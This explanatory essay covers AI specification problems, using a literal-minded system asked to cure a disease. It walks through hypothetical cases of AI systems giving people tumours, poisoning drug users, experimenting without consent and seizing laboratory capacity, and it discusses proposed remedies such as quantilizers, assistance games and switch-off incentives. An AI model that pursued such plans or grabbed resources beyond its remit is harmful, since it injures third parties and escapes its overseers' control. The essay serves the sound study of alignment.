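# Asking a literal-minded AI to cure a disease: how a narrow request can disturb the economy and society

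## What it means to grant a wish literally

A person who tells an AI system to "cure this disease" has named only one quantity, the number of people who have the disease. The person hasn't specified whose laboratories the system may use, who will pay for the work, what will happen to the clinics that now treat the disease, or how pension funds will cope if their members live longer. These gaps rarely matter between people, because a doctor who hears the request fills them in from ordinary knowledge of what other people would mind. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, worry about a system that doesn't fill them in. They usually compare it to the genie of folk tales, who grants a wish exactly as worded.

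A *literal-minded system* pursues the objective as stated, whether or not it could work out what the person meant. The *objective* is the quantity or condition the system uses to rank possible plans. The *specification* is the written or coded statement of what the system should do, and it may leave out things people care about. "Cure this disease" is a very short specification, which an engineer might turn into the objective "as few cases as possible" or "no cases left". It is also a *bounded instruction*, a request for one limited result, unlike "make everybody healthier", which has no finishing point. Whether a bounded instruction is safe depends on how the system picks a plan.

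### How a planner ranks its plans

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explained the procedure with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron in Disney's *Fantasia*. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the long-term safety of AI. Suppose the broom runs a computer program. Mickey first writes a scoring function, U, which gives every outcome a number. For each action a in the set of available actions A, the program predicts the average score, E[U | a], and it looks for the action with the highest one. A real program has no time to check every action, so it outputs the best one it finds.

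Curing the disease can be scored in the same way as the cauldron, with 1 if the disease is gone and 0 if it is not, so a plan's expected score is its chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan using spare laboratory capacity has a 95 per cent chance, and that a plan which also takes over laboratories serving other patients has a 96 per cent chance. The system takes the second plan. It may have predicted in full detail how much longer those other patients would wait, but the score has no term for waiting, so no number of waiting patients can outweigh the extra percentage point.

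Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe the same problem on the scale of a room. A robot has to move a box across the room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues argue that a system rewarded only for its task might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

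Limiting the goal to one cauldron gives less protection than it seems to. Mickey's broom scores nothing extra for filling a second cauldron, but it can never be certain that the first is full. As Soares points out, a system that is 99.9 per cent sure and has resources left over will look for ways to use them to raise that figure slightly, for instance by fetching more water in case the cauldron leaks. Mickey wanted a broom that does not try too hard, but he did not include that in the score. A system told to eliminate a disease would likewise keep testing people long after the last known case, as long as one more test made success slightly more probable.

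Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and lead author of a standard AI textbook, described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system optimises a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. This happens because the system will keep giving up more of what the objective omits as long as doing so gains even a little more of what it includes.

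The word "often" matters in that claim. A post on the Alignment Forum, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, observes that the claim is not obviously true in every case. It probably holds when the system drives a variable to a value that would never arise naturally, but this is less clear when the variable only has to reach a plausible value. Curing a disease that nobody has ever cured looks like the first situation, and renewing a prescription looks like the second. An omitted quantity can also stay the same or even improve. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want, so disturbing it is more likely to make things worse than better. That seems reasonable, though they argue from plausibility and did not measure the effect.

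### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living beings), saw the problem with granting requests literally when the most impressive learning machines played checkers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) noted that many old tales treat magic as "literal-minded". King Midas, the best-known example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which Wiener retells, a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. The father never said that he did not want the money if it meant his son's death. In his later book *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener concluded that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should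 have asked for", and he expected automation to do the same.

In 1960 Wiener warned that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was speaking of machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to step in before the action is complete. Speed is not the only problem, since a person may have the power to stop a machine but lack the facts that would show it needs stopping. Wiener compares this to a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because his nerves do not signal the position of his legs. A bad specification therefore does less damage where somebody can watch the work and interrupt it. A drug trial lasts years, which leaves time to interrupt it, but the people watching may not know what to look for.

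Sixty-odd years later, the comparison with magic is in practical use. Liming Zhu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, likens today's AI agents to wish-granting genies. These agents are systems that receive a goal and work out the steps themselves.

### The Outcome Pump

The obvious remedy is to add whatever the wish left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher at MIRI, tried this in a thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagined a mindless device, the Outcome Pump, so that malice could not explain the results. The Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Somebody who sets it to "heads" and tosses a coin will see heads. The user can also grade outcomes by giving better ones a lower probability of a reset, and the Pump then tends to produce an outcome with a very high grade. It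 cannot break the laws of physics.

The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The Pump does not accept English, so the user holds up a photograph, has the scanners match it to her whole body, and grades futures as better the farther she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air and rapidly away from the centre, so this future gets a high grade.

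The Pump has a safety feature called the Emergency Regret Button. The time machine resets nearly every future in which the user presses it, which is supposed to prevent results the user would regret. But a future in which the user dies before reaching the button also satisfies the rule, and this is what happens when a burning beam falls from the sky onto the user.

Yudkowsky then patches the wish so that a reset is almost certain in any future that scatters the building over too large a volume. The building stays up, but the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He goes through some of what further patches would have to settle. The mother should come out without burns, and preferably without lasting trauma. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die fetching a fireman, though better if it survived. Saving her should not cause another person's death, but would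 it be acceptable if a murderer died trying to save her? The wish doesn't specify any of this, even though the user could answer most of these questions immediately.

A human rescuer does not need the list. A fireman would never think of getting the woman out by blowing up the house, because people discard plans they find monstrous before they notice having considered them. For the same reason, the person making the wish does not notice what it leaves out. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In his view, the only safe genie is one that shares all the judgements of the person wishing, and with such a genie the wording hardly matters.

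How far this applies to a real system depends on how many routes the system can find. The Pump can reach any future that physics permits, and no real planner comes near that. Yudkowsky allows for this by recognising, besides safe and unsafe genies, genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". Not everyone at MIRI concluded that designers must start from the whole of morality. Soares argued that reducing the risk of accidents means beginning with goals of limited scope, and thought the hard work lay in building systems that learn what people value. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Soares also thought that nobody yet knew how to make a powerful system stay within a limited goal.

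Incomplete lists are a nuisance even when an AI has little power. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher who studies how people and robots interact, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that she had often got stuck behind stalled self-driving cars in San Francisco. The cars were avoiding contact with a moving object, as programmed, but the object was something like a plastic bag in the wind.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay to correct readers who had cited it as proof that he and MIRI once thought it very hard to get a superintelligent machine to understand or predict human values. He replies that the essay concerns the complexity of the values themselves, meaning roughly the length of the shortest description that would cover every judgement a person would make. That length matters for what a designer has to get a machine to *want*, but it implies nothing about what the machine can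 understand. A system might predict perfectly that the user would be horrified by the explosion and still rank the explosion first, if its objective doesn't take that horror into account.

### Side effects, externalities and prices

A *side effect* is a change that the person giving the instruction neither asked for nor ruled out. The broken vase is one. Side effects can also be good, such as a pleasant draught from a window that the robot opened to get the box through.

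An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on other people and that the decision-maker does not pay for or receive. In *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, Helbling (2010) gives the standard case of a factory whose smoke lowers a nearby home owner's quality of life. The factory's accounts include its fuel and wages but not the neighbour's loss, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay for that loss too. Externalities can also be benefits, as when one company's research helps other people make discoveries. If the robot breaks its owner's vase, that is a side effect of the owner's instruction but not an externality, because the owner bears the loss. If it breaks a visitor's vase and nobody pays for it, it is both. Amodei and colleagues regard avoiding side effects as a stand-in for what people really care about, which is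 avoiding harm to others, and they remark that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everybody likes.

A *price effect*, which economists call a pecuniary externality, is a gain or loss that reaches others only through changed prices or demand. When city people buy second homes in a village, house prices rise, and a young couple who grew up there can no longer afford one. The newcomers have not damaged any house or used up anything that belonged to the couple, and sellers receive whatever extra the buyers pay.

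For this reason, a changed price or a lost income is not by itself a loss to society, because it moves money from one person to another. The US government makes the same distinction in its official accounts. Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines* (2023) describes a federal rule that led employers to pay higher wages, which the government's analysis recorded as "transfers" and left out of the benefits. Similarly, if a cure empties a clinic, the owners lose their income, but the patients and insurers who used to pay them keep that money, and the nurses and scanners become available to others. Society loses only if those resources go unused, for example if the nurses sit idle for a year when they could have been treating other patients. The owners' loss is still real, and a government may well decide to compensate them.

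The rule has exceptions that matter when markets are under strain. Dávila and Korinek, in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, show that price effects can make an economy less efficient when people cannot insure themselves fully, or when the amount they can borrow depends on the price of what they own. For example, if a company has borrowed against its buildings and their price falls, the lender might cut the loan, forcing the company to drop a project that would have paid for itself. The value of that project is lost, not transferred to someone else.

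### Effects of the method and effects of success

In *The Monkey's Paw*, the father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The harm comes from how the wish is granted, since the money itself would have been welcome. Midas is harmed by the gold itself, and would have starved however gently the spell worked. The consequences of a cure can be divided in the same way. *Effects of the method* come from how the system reached the result, such as laboratories taken from other patients. *Effects of success* come from the result itself, such as a larger number of pensioners because fewer people die.

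If somebody had found the finished cure in a drawer, and nobody had to give up anything to develop it, whatever would still happen is an effect of success rather than of the search for the cure. Laboratories would keep working on other patients' diseases, but the pension fund would still have to pay out for longer, and the clinic would still empty.

Wiener also gives an example of success that involves no magic, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The program works, but the owner goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles he cannot sell, having learned too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory had no accident, and making the same number of bottles in a cleaner or kinder way would not have saved him.

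More careful wording, or a system with better judgement, might conceivably prevent harm caused by the method of finding a cure, but not harm caused by the cure itself. A second plan may reach the same cure without taking anyone's laboratory, so a system that gave some weight to other patients could avoid that harm and still do what it was told. The pension fund will need more money under any plan, because the extra pensioners are the people the cure was for. The best-known thought experiments about an AI told to cure cancer concern the method.

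## Asking for a cancer cure as fast as possible

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of advanced AI, Stuart Russell imagines a system asked to find the best cure for cancer quickly. The system gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run its trials. Leslie's review of the book in *Nature*, *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019), called this and similar examples "bemusing".

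The plan is monstrous, but it satisfies the request. An ordinary trial needs volunteers who already have the right kind of cancer, and finding them takes time. A system that gives people the disease has all the subjects it needs. The request is for a cure as fast as possible, with no conditions about consent or anybody's health in the meantime, so making the whole world ill doesn't count against the plan.

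The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours published a cancer example with a different objective, which the blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes at length in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017). A pharmaceutical company uses machine-learning algorithms to design and test new compounds. As the algorithms improve, the staff have less to contribute, and the company lets the system run more of its own experiments. Eventually the company gives it the goal of "reducing the incidence of cancer" (the rate of new cases). The system produces a compound that prevents cancer very well in early tests, and after several years people everywhere are taking it. Then a molecular clock inside the compound releases a toxin that kills anyone with a trace of it in their body. This serves the goal because people who die before they develop cancer never become new cases. The system had predicted that the drug would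 work only if it was widely used, so it had combined the poison with a medicine that people would want.

The company's objective counted cases of cancer but did not measure whether people were alive. Counting cases penalises Russell's plan, since giving everybody tumours greatly increases the number of new cases, so a designer who had read only Russell's example might switch to it and feel safer. But the plan could still get the better score if the objective adds up cases over the next thousand years and the alternative is no cure at all, because one terrible year followed by a permanent cure could mean fewer cases in total.

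*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a less lurid example, in which a team asks a machine-learning system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies. It might reject a plan to multiply robotic laboratories, which would run experiments quickly and efficiently but do great damage to the biosphere. The objective leaves out the natural environment. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) raises a similar worry about today's language models if an operator tells one to treat a single metric as its objective, to the exclusion of all others.

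Both Parkinson's plans work by acquiring more equipment, and the researchers object only to how the second kind of equipment affects everything around it. Taylor and colleagues want to be able to ask for a cure "without doing anything drastic", but they report that simple attempts to define this condition formally usually reward something unintended.

Rented computers alone might not be enough for a system to find a cure. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that extra computing power lets an AI run faster or run many copies of itself, but some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments. Other people are already using those laboratories and workers.

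### Buying up the laboratories

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system can cure a cancer in three ways. Ordinary trials take 12 years. Buying up most of the world's laboratory capacity and running everything at once takes 5. Experimenting on people without their consent takes 1. The instruction is to find the cure as fast as possible, so a plan's score is minus the number of years it takes. The third plan scores highest, at −1, so the system chooses it.

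The person who gave the instruction is horrified and forbids such experiments. Of the remaining options, buying the laboratories has the best score, −5, so the system buys them. No rule prevents this, since the purchases are legal and every seller has agreed to the price.

If the system ends up with 70 per cent of the world's laboratory capacity, hospitals that used to send their blood samples and biopsies to those laboratories must compete for the other 30 per cent. Building new laboratories and training their staff takes time, so the price of a test rises until enough customers give up. Those customers are the ones who can't pay, and they may need the tests most. A clinic in a poor district stops screening for heart disease while a private hospital across town continues. Research groups that rented equipment by the month have to stop work on other diseases, and some of their technicians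 leave for the higher wages the system offers.

Part of this is only a price effect, since the owners of the remaining laboratories gain what the hospitals lose. But nobody benefits when a patient's heart disease goes undiagnosed for a year, and results from the abandoned research will arrive late or never. After the five years, the system has its cure and no further use for the laboratories, so any company that expanded to meet the demand has to shrink again.

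A human company would probably never get this far, because each laboratory it bought would raise the price of the next, until another one cost more than it was worth to the company. Rising prices are the usual way other people's needs restrain a buyer. They restrain this system only when it runs out of money, because its score depends only on how many years the cure takes.

The purchase isn't obviously wrong. If the cancer kills a million people a year (another invented number), a cure that comes seven years earlier could save up to seven million lives. The tests and research that the world gives up might have saved fewer. A health minister who saw both figures might go ahead and compensate the hospitals. The system never compares them, and it would buy the laboratories even if that caused seventy million deaths.

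Explicitly forbidding the system to buy the laboratories wouldn't protect the hospitals either, because it could rent the laboratories or hire away their staff. The cure might then take five and a half years instead of five, and the hospitals would be disrupted almost as much.

### How a limited goal can call for unlimited effort

"As fast as possible" is an open-ended request because there is nearly always some way to finish a day sooner. Leaving those words out helps less than one might expect, for the same reason that Mickey's broom kept fetching water.

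Suppose a system scores 1 for a cure, however long it takes, and 0 for no cure. Its first plan has a 99 per cent chance of success, and every further hundred laboratories divides the chance of failure by ten. The first extra hundred raise the chance of success to 99.9 per cent, and the second raise it to 99.99. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the objective includes no penalty for using more laboratories. The system therefore takes all the laboratories it can get, even though no plan can score more than 1.

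If the designer sets a penalty of 0.1 of a percentage point for every hundred laboratories, the system takes the first hundred, which gain it 0.9, and leaves the second hundred, which would gain it only 0.09. This works if the penalty roughly matches what the laboratories are worth to everybody else, so the designer needs to know who else uses them and what for.

An AI may also keep working after it appears to have succeeded, because it cannot be certain that it has. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has to make only 1000 paperclips, and that uses every resource it has to check that it made 1000 and that its sensors had no faults. In the comments under *Genies and wishes in the context of computer science*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter proposes a film in which an AI enslaves humanity to build microprocessors because it needs computing power to prove a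 theorem. The hero works out the proof with pen and paper and shows it to the AI, which prints the result and halts. Another commenter objects that the AI would not halt, because it could never be perfectly certain that the proof was correct. The hardware that checked the proof might be corrupted, so the AI would keep building more hardware to check again. A cancer cure is a much less clear finishing point than a proof, because a tumour can come back years after treatment.

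One response is to have the system settle for a plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing optimisation with satisficing as part of a wider economic reform. A satisficing system might accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of a cure. Taylor and colleagues explain that the first acceptable plan may be an extreme one, a flaw Bostrom acknowledged. A system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, might first consider making as many as physically possible, and that plan could easily pass. In the cancer example, all three plans might pass, and the system could experiment on people without consent merely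 because it considered that plan first.

Jessica Taylor, who led the paper that gave the Parkinson's example, proposed a different rule in 2015. Her "quantilizer" ranks a collection of possible actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent. Suppose the collection consists of research proposals that human scientists might write, and one in a million involves experiments without consent. Drawing only from the top 1 per cent makes any proposal at most 100 times as likely to be picked as in a random draw from the whole collection. The chance of picking a proposal with experiments without consent is therefore at most 1 in 10,000.

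Taylor and colleagues say the difficulty is finding a collection of actions in which a random one is safe and yet one from the top 1 per cent will probably work. If nobody knows how to cure the cancer, perhaps none of the scientists' proposals would work. Adding stranger plans might include one that does, but it also makes a random draw more dangerous. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues noted that many AI systems avoided excessive effort simply because they lacked the resources and ability, and that this would become harder to rely on as the systems improved.

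### Would anybody build such a machine?

Kaufman had been talking to people who doubted that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, deserved to be a priority, and they often wanted an example of what might go wrong. His post collects five, including the Parkinson's plan, the 80,000 Hours drug and a machine that turns everything into computers to calculate digits of pi. They struck him as silly, and he wrote that he had never seen an example to which he could respond "yes, I see how that could happen". A reader can always ask "but why wouldn't you just" prevent the disaster in some obvious way, and critics who notice this become much less willing to engage. He added in a footnote that 80,000 Hours might be replacing its example.

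Kaufman's complaint is hard to answer in the case of the poisoned drug. That story works only if a company lets its system act freely, regulators miss a hidden toxin, and practically everybody takes the new medicine. The Parkinson's example is more convincing because the researchers ask only for plans, although they could presumably read the plan about robotic laboratories and reject it. A budget would probably be enough to restrain the system that buys up laboratories, so long as the system can't raise its own money and whoever sets the budget takes the hospitals into account. Kaufman is criticizing the examples, and a silly example doesn't refute the argument behind it. Still, he has a point that it is very easy to describe what could happen with other threats to human survival.

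Leslie's more basic objection was that Russell reduces intelligence to skill at achieving objectives. Besides the tumours, he cited Russell's domestic robot that roasts the pet cat to feed a hungry child, and commented, "One struggles to identify any intelligence here." Russell does use that definition, but in *If We Succeed* (2022) he calls it a mistake to extend it from humans, who have their own objectives, to machines that pursue whatever fixed objective somebody gave them. Both men therefore agree that the robot is badly designed. Whether to call it intelligent matters less than whether a system could be clever enough to cure cancer and still take the request literally.

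The LessWrong post about genies argues that this is not a natural thing to build. Typing "cure cancer" into a computer produces an error message, because an optimisation program needs a formal description of what to search through and what to look for. Programmers would first build a crude model of the chemistry of human cells, then define a value for each chemical, such as the fraction of cancer cells it strongly disrupts multiplied by the fraction of healthy cells it does not. With invented numbers, water scores 0 × 1 = 0 and bleach scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a drug that disrupts 90 per cent of the cancer cells and spares 95 per cent of the healthy ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The program may still produce surprises, such as a drug that damages an organ missing from the model, but it can't buy up laboratories, because its model contains only cells and chemicals.

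The post then turns to a machine that does accept English. The machine first receives a spoken sentence as a mere pattern of sound. It has to explain the pattern by working backwards to the speaker's throat, then the brain, and finally the ideas that produced the sentence. Somebody would still have to turn this model of the speaker into a goal for the machine. A careless speaker who says "cure cancer" has never considered that killing everyone would also end cancer, so that connection played no part in producing the sentence. Finding it is a separate and very difficult problem. People assume that a genie that does what it is told must be easier to make than one that does what is meant, because it is less useful. According to the post, this distinction mostly serves people who want an excuse.

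A model of cells is enough for finding a drug. One commenter asked about an AI that would also produce the cure and deliver it to everyone who needs it, which would require a model that includes factories, hospitals and people. The writer replied that engineers would define such a goal only after they had the model, and would keep running the program on the model alone and inspecting the results. This is a sensible safeguard, much like reading the Parkinson's plan before approving it, but it depends on the inspector thinking to check for side effects, such as a change in the price of a blood test.

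The title of another LessWrong post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), sums up the usual reply. As in Yudkowsky's note on the Outcome Pump, a system can understand a request perfectly without changing its objective. Soares points out that the designers would have to build something that makes the change. He adds that false beliefs tend to lower a system's score, which gives it a reason to correct them, but a mistaken objective doesn't lower the score, because the system calculates the score from that objective.

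The reply shows that a system could understand a request and still pursue something else. It does less to settle the LessWrong writer's doubt that engineers would end up with such a system. That seems to depend on how they supply the objective. Engineers who write the score by hand will get a literal-minded system, which becomes more dangerous as its model covers more of the world. The makers of today's language models instead train them to respond well to requests in ordinary English, as a way of trying to capture what people mean. Soares worries that a trained system may learn an objective that matches the intended one in every situation its makers tried but differs in others.

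### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell remarks that when a genie grants three wishes, the third is always to undo the first two. He proposes that we stop giving machines a fixed objective. Machines would instead aim to satisfy people's preferences, starting out uncertain what those are. A command such as "cure cancer as fast as possible" would then be evidence of what somebody wants, and so would everything else that people choose, permit or refrain from doing. For example, doctors ask for consent even though they could test drugs faster without it.

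The mathematical version is the *assistance game*, which in the simplest case has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's job is to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. The robot starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each set of preferences the human might have, and revises these probabilities as it observes the human's actions.

The choice between running ordinary trials and buying the laboratories shows why such a robot would ask questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary trials have a value of 0. Buying the laboratories saves seven years, so it has a value of +7 if the person doesn't mind what happens to other patients, and −20 if she does. The robot assigns a 90 per cent probability to her not minding. If it can't ask her, buying is worth 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 20 = 4.3 on average, which is more than 0, so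 it buys. If it can ask, it will buy the laboratories if she says she doesn't mind and run ordinary trials if she says she does. That is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.3 on average, and asking has almost no downside, so the robot asks.

Uncertainty alone didn't protect the other patients, since the system that couldn't ask still bought the laboratories. Russell argues more generally that a machine has a reason to hold back only if it can learn more about people's preferences. Otherwise, it can average over the possibilities, and it then behaves like a machine with a fixed objective.

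Similarly, if the person rushes to turn the machine off, she gives it evidence that it is doing something she doesn't want. Russell reports that a robot uncertain about a human's preferences never has an incentive to stop the human from switching it off. Such a robot will also generally avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know, so it would have a reason not to empty the world's laboratories.

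All of this depends on the robot being uncertain about the right things. If the system in the example is 100 per cent sure that the person doesn't mind, buying is worth 7 whether it asks or not, so it has no reason to ask. Taylor and colleagues warn that if such a system were "confidently wrong", the usual incentives to gather resources would return immediately. They imagine one that becomes confident that what humans value is the sensation of pleasure, and acquires resources to put as many people as possible on opiates.

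The prior raises a further problem, which *Book Review* (2020), an essay about *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes with one of Russell's examples. Somebody values paperclips at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, but a robot has excellent evidence that she values them at 80 cents. If the robot's prior doesn't include the possibility that the value depends on the day, no amount of evidence will lead the robot to that conclusion. If the prior includes every possibility, the robot learns only what a paperclip is worth to this person at 12:08 a.m. on 14 January, when she is standing in her bedroom. According to the essay, Russell admits that there is "no working example" of an AI that can solve this kind of problem. A system that buys up laboratories could have the same problem. If its prior allows for people who mind dangerous experiments, but not for people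 who mind expensive blood tests, it will ask about the experiments but not about the tests.

In a game with two players, the system puts even a good question only to the person who gave the instruction, and not to the hospitals that would lose their laboratories. She may have cancer herself, and she may well tell the system to buy the laboratories. Russell writes that when a machine recommends a medical treatment, the preferences that matter include those of patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers. Among the open problems he lists is how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person.

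## Naming one measure of health and leaving out everything else

The objective of the system that bought up the laboratories counted the years until a cure and left out the hospitals. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the conditions under which an omission like this is certain to do harm, whatever route the system takes. Its theorem makes Russell's remark about extreme values precise.

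### The theorem

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as health, housing and clean air, each measured by a number. A state s of the world is a list of these L numbers. The person's welfare, U(s), rises when any attribute rises. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are physically possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so she can't have as much as she likes of everything. If the world has 100 units of labour and materials, for instance, C could be the number of units in use minus 100. Each attribute i also can't fall below a floor, bᵢ.

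The person can change the world only through a machine. She gives it a proxy objective, V, which depends on J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. V might include just one attribute or all but one. Increasing any included attribute always raises V. The machine changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until V is as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about how the machine works.

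Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles at some final state z, then zₖ = bₖ for every unnamed attribute k, meaning that everything the objective leaves out ends up at its floor. If clean air were still above its floor, the machine could give up a little of it, which would free some labour and materials to improve health slightly. This would raise V, which depends on health and not on air, so the world would not yet have settled. The same swap is possible as long as any unnamed attribute is above its floor.

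That alone doesn't prove harm, since life at the floor might be tolerable. The main theorem deals with this. It calls optimisation *u-costly* if welfare is bound to sink to the level u or lower as the machine carries on. The statement is then:

The following two conditions are equivalent. The first is that, for every u, the set of feasible states (C(s) ≤ 0) with utility U(s) of at least u is compact. The second is that, for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on J of the L attributes (J < L), and every attribute k that the proxy leaves out, there is a number B such that optimising the proxy is u-costly whenever bₖ, the lower bound on attribute k, is less than B.

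*Compact* here means roughly that the states which are both possible and good enough don't extend to infinity. If the world is pushed far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. This condition usually holds when each further unit of a good is worth less than the one before, or takes more resources to provide. It fails for a person who thinks a unit of health is exactly as good as a unit of housing, however little housing is left. She loses nothing when one is swapped for the other, and the theorem doesn't guarantee her any harm.

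The number B depends on u, so the theorem means that for any disaster, however bad, there is a floor low enough to make that disaster certain. It doesn't imply ruin in a world whose floors are already fixed.

### A hundred units

An invented economy has 100 units of labour and materials. Health gets h of them, and housing, schools and clean air share the rest equally. Welfare is ln h + 3 ln((100 − h)/3). The logarithm makes each extra unit of a good add less welfare than the last. One more unit of housing adds about 1/30 when people have 30 units, and about 1/5 when they have 5. A system is told to raise health, so its score is h.

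| Health (the system's score) | Each of the other three goods | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 12.51 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.88 |
| 70 | 10 | 11.16 |
| 97 | 1 | 4.57 |

The request helps at first. At h = 10, another unit adds about 1/10 to welfare through health and takes away only about 1/30 by reducing other goods. At h = 25 the gain and loss are equal, and every unit after that does more harm than good. By about h = 46, welfare is back where it started, although the health score has more than quadrupled. Someone watching only the score would see steady improvement from 10 to 97. As h rises further and the other goods approach zero, welfare falls without limit.

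A legal minimum for each of the other goods changes this result a great deal. If the law guarantees 20 units of each, the system has to stop at h = 40, where welfare is 12.68. That is better than at the start, even though the system has still pushed every other good down to its minimum. With a guarantee of only 10 units, it stops at h = 70 and people are worse off than at the start. They break even with a guarantee of about 18 units.

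Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a different example, a service that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. In the calculation, total welfare rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two of the four goals they include. Like the hundred units, this is a mathematical illustration, not a measurement of a real service.

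### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem requires an objective that always rewards more. It applies in full to a system that scores its *chance* of a cure, because the system can always raise that chance a little, as it did by adding laboratories. If the chance is 1 − e^(−h/10), another invented formula, it rises only from 99.91 to 99.994 per cent between h = 70 and h = 97, while welfare drops from 11.16 to 4.57. Curing one disease does have an end point, and if the score instead reached its maximum at h = 25 and stayed flat, the system would have no reason to take a 26th unit.

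The theorem also assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources. A search for new drugs on computers that would otherwise sit idle takes very little from housing or schools. A cure can even increase the total resources, because people who were too ill to work can go back to their jobs. If the economy grows to 120 units, health can have 25 and each of the other goods nearly 32, which is more than before. But this only delays the conflict, because a machine that keeps going will eventually run out of improvements that leave nobody worse off, and must then take the next unit from somebody.

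The model also has no prices. Suppose the system has to pay for each unit what it is worth to the people who lose it, and its score is the value of the health, ln h, minus its payments. It then stops at h = 25, the best point for everybody, even though nobody told it about housing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the general result behind this, the first welfare theorem of economics. If people can trade everything they care about, including effects on third parties, and markets are perfectly competitive, then trade leads to a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The paper treats this as a form of alignment, but one that weights people by what they own to begin with, so a patient with no money has almost no influence on the price of a blood test.

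People also can't fully trade everything they value, such as fair treatment and looking after one's own children, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention. In the invented economy, suppose nobody owns the air, so the system pays for housing and schools but takes air for free. Starting from h = 10, it takes the air first. With 39 units of health, 30 each of housing and schools, and 1 of air, welfare is 10.47, well below the original 12.51. The system leaves housing and schools alone because another unit of health is now worth less than the price of a unit of either, but it still gains by taking the last unit of air. Charging a system for only some of what it takes can concentrate the damage on whatever remains free.

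Side effects can also occur when the objective is not at fault. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls in the road. Everyone agreed that the cars should not run into things, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds, so a complete list of attributes would not have helped. Their engineers later added this knowledge.

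### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that harm is no longer guaranteed if the machine must keep every unnamed attribute exactly as it was, because any gain in the score is then a gain in welfare. They admit that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is difficult. In the economy of a hundred units, the rule would also prevent the machine from improving health at all, because every unit is in use and more health requires taking units from something else.

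Their other remedy is to let the person replace the objective, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. This doesn't work with every machine. If a machine destroys a great deal of housing for a tiny gain in health, its score still rises, and the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately, which gains the person nothing. They therefore assume an *efficient* machine, which reduces unnamed attributes only as much as it must to raise the named ones.

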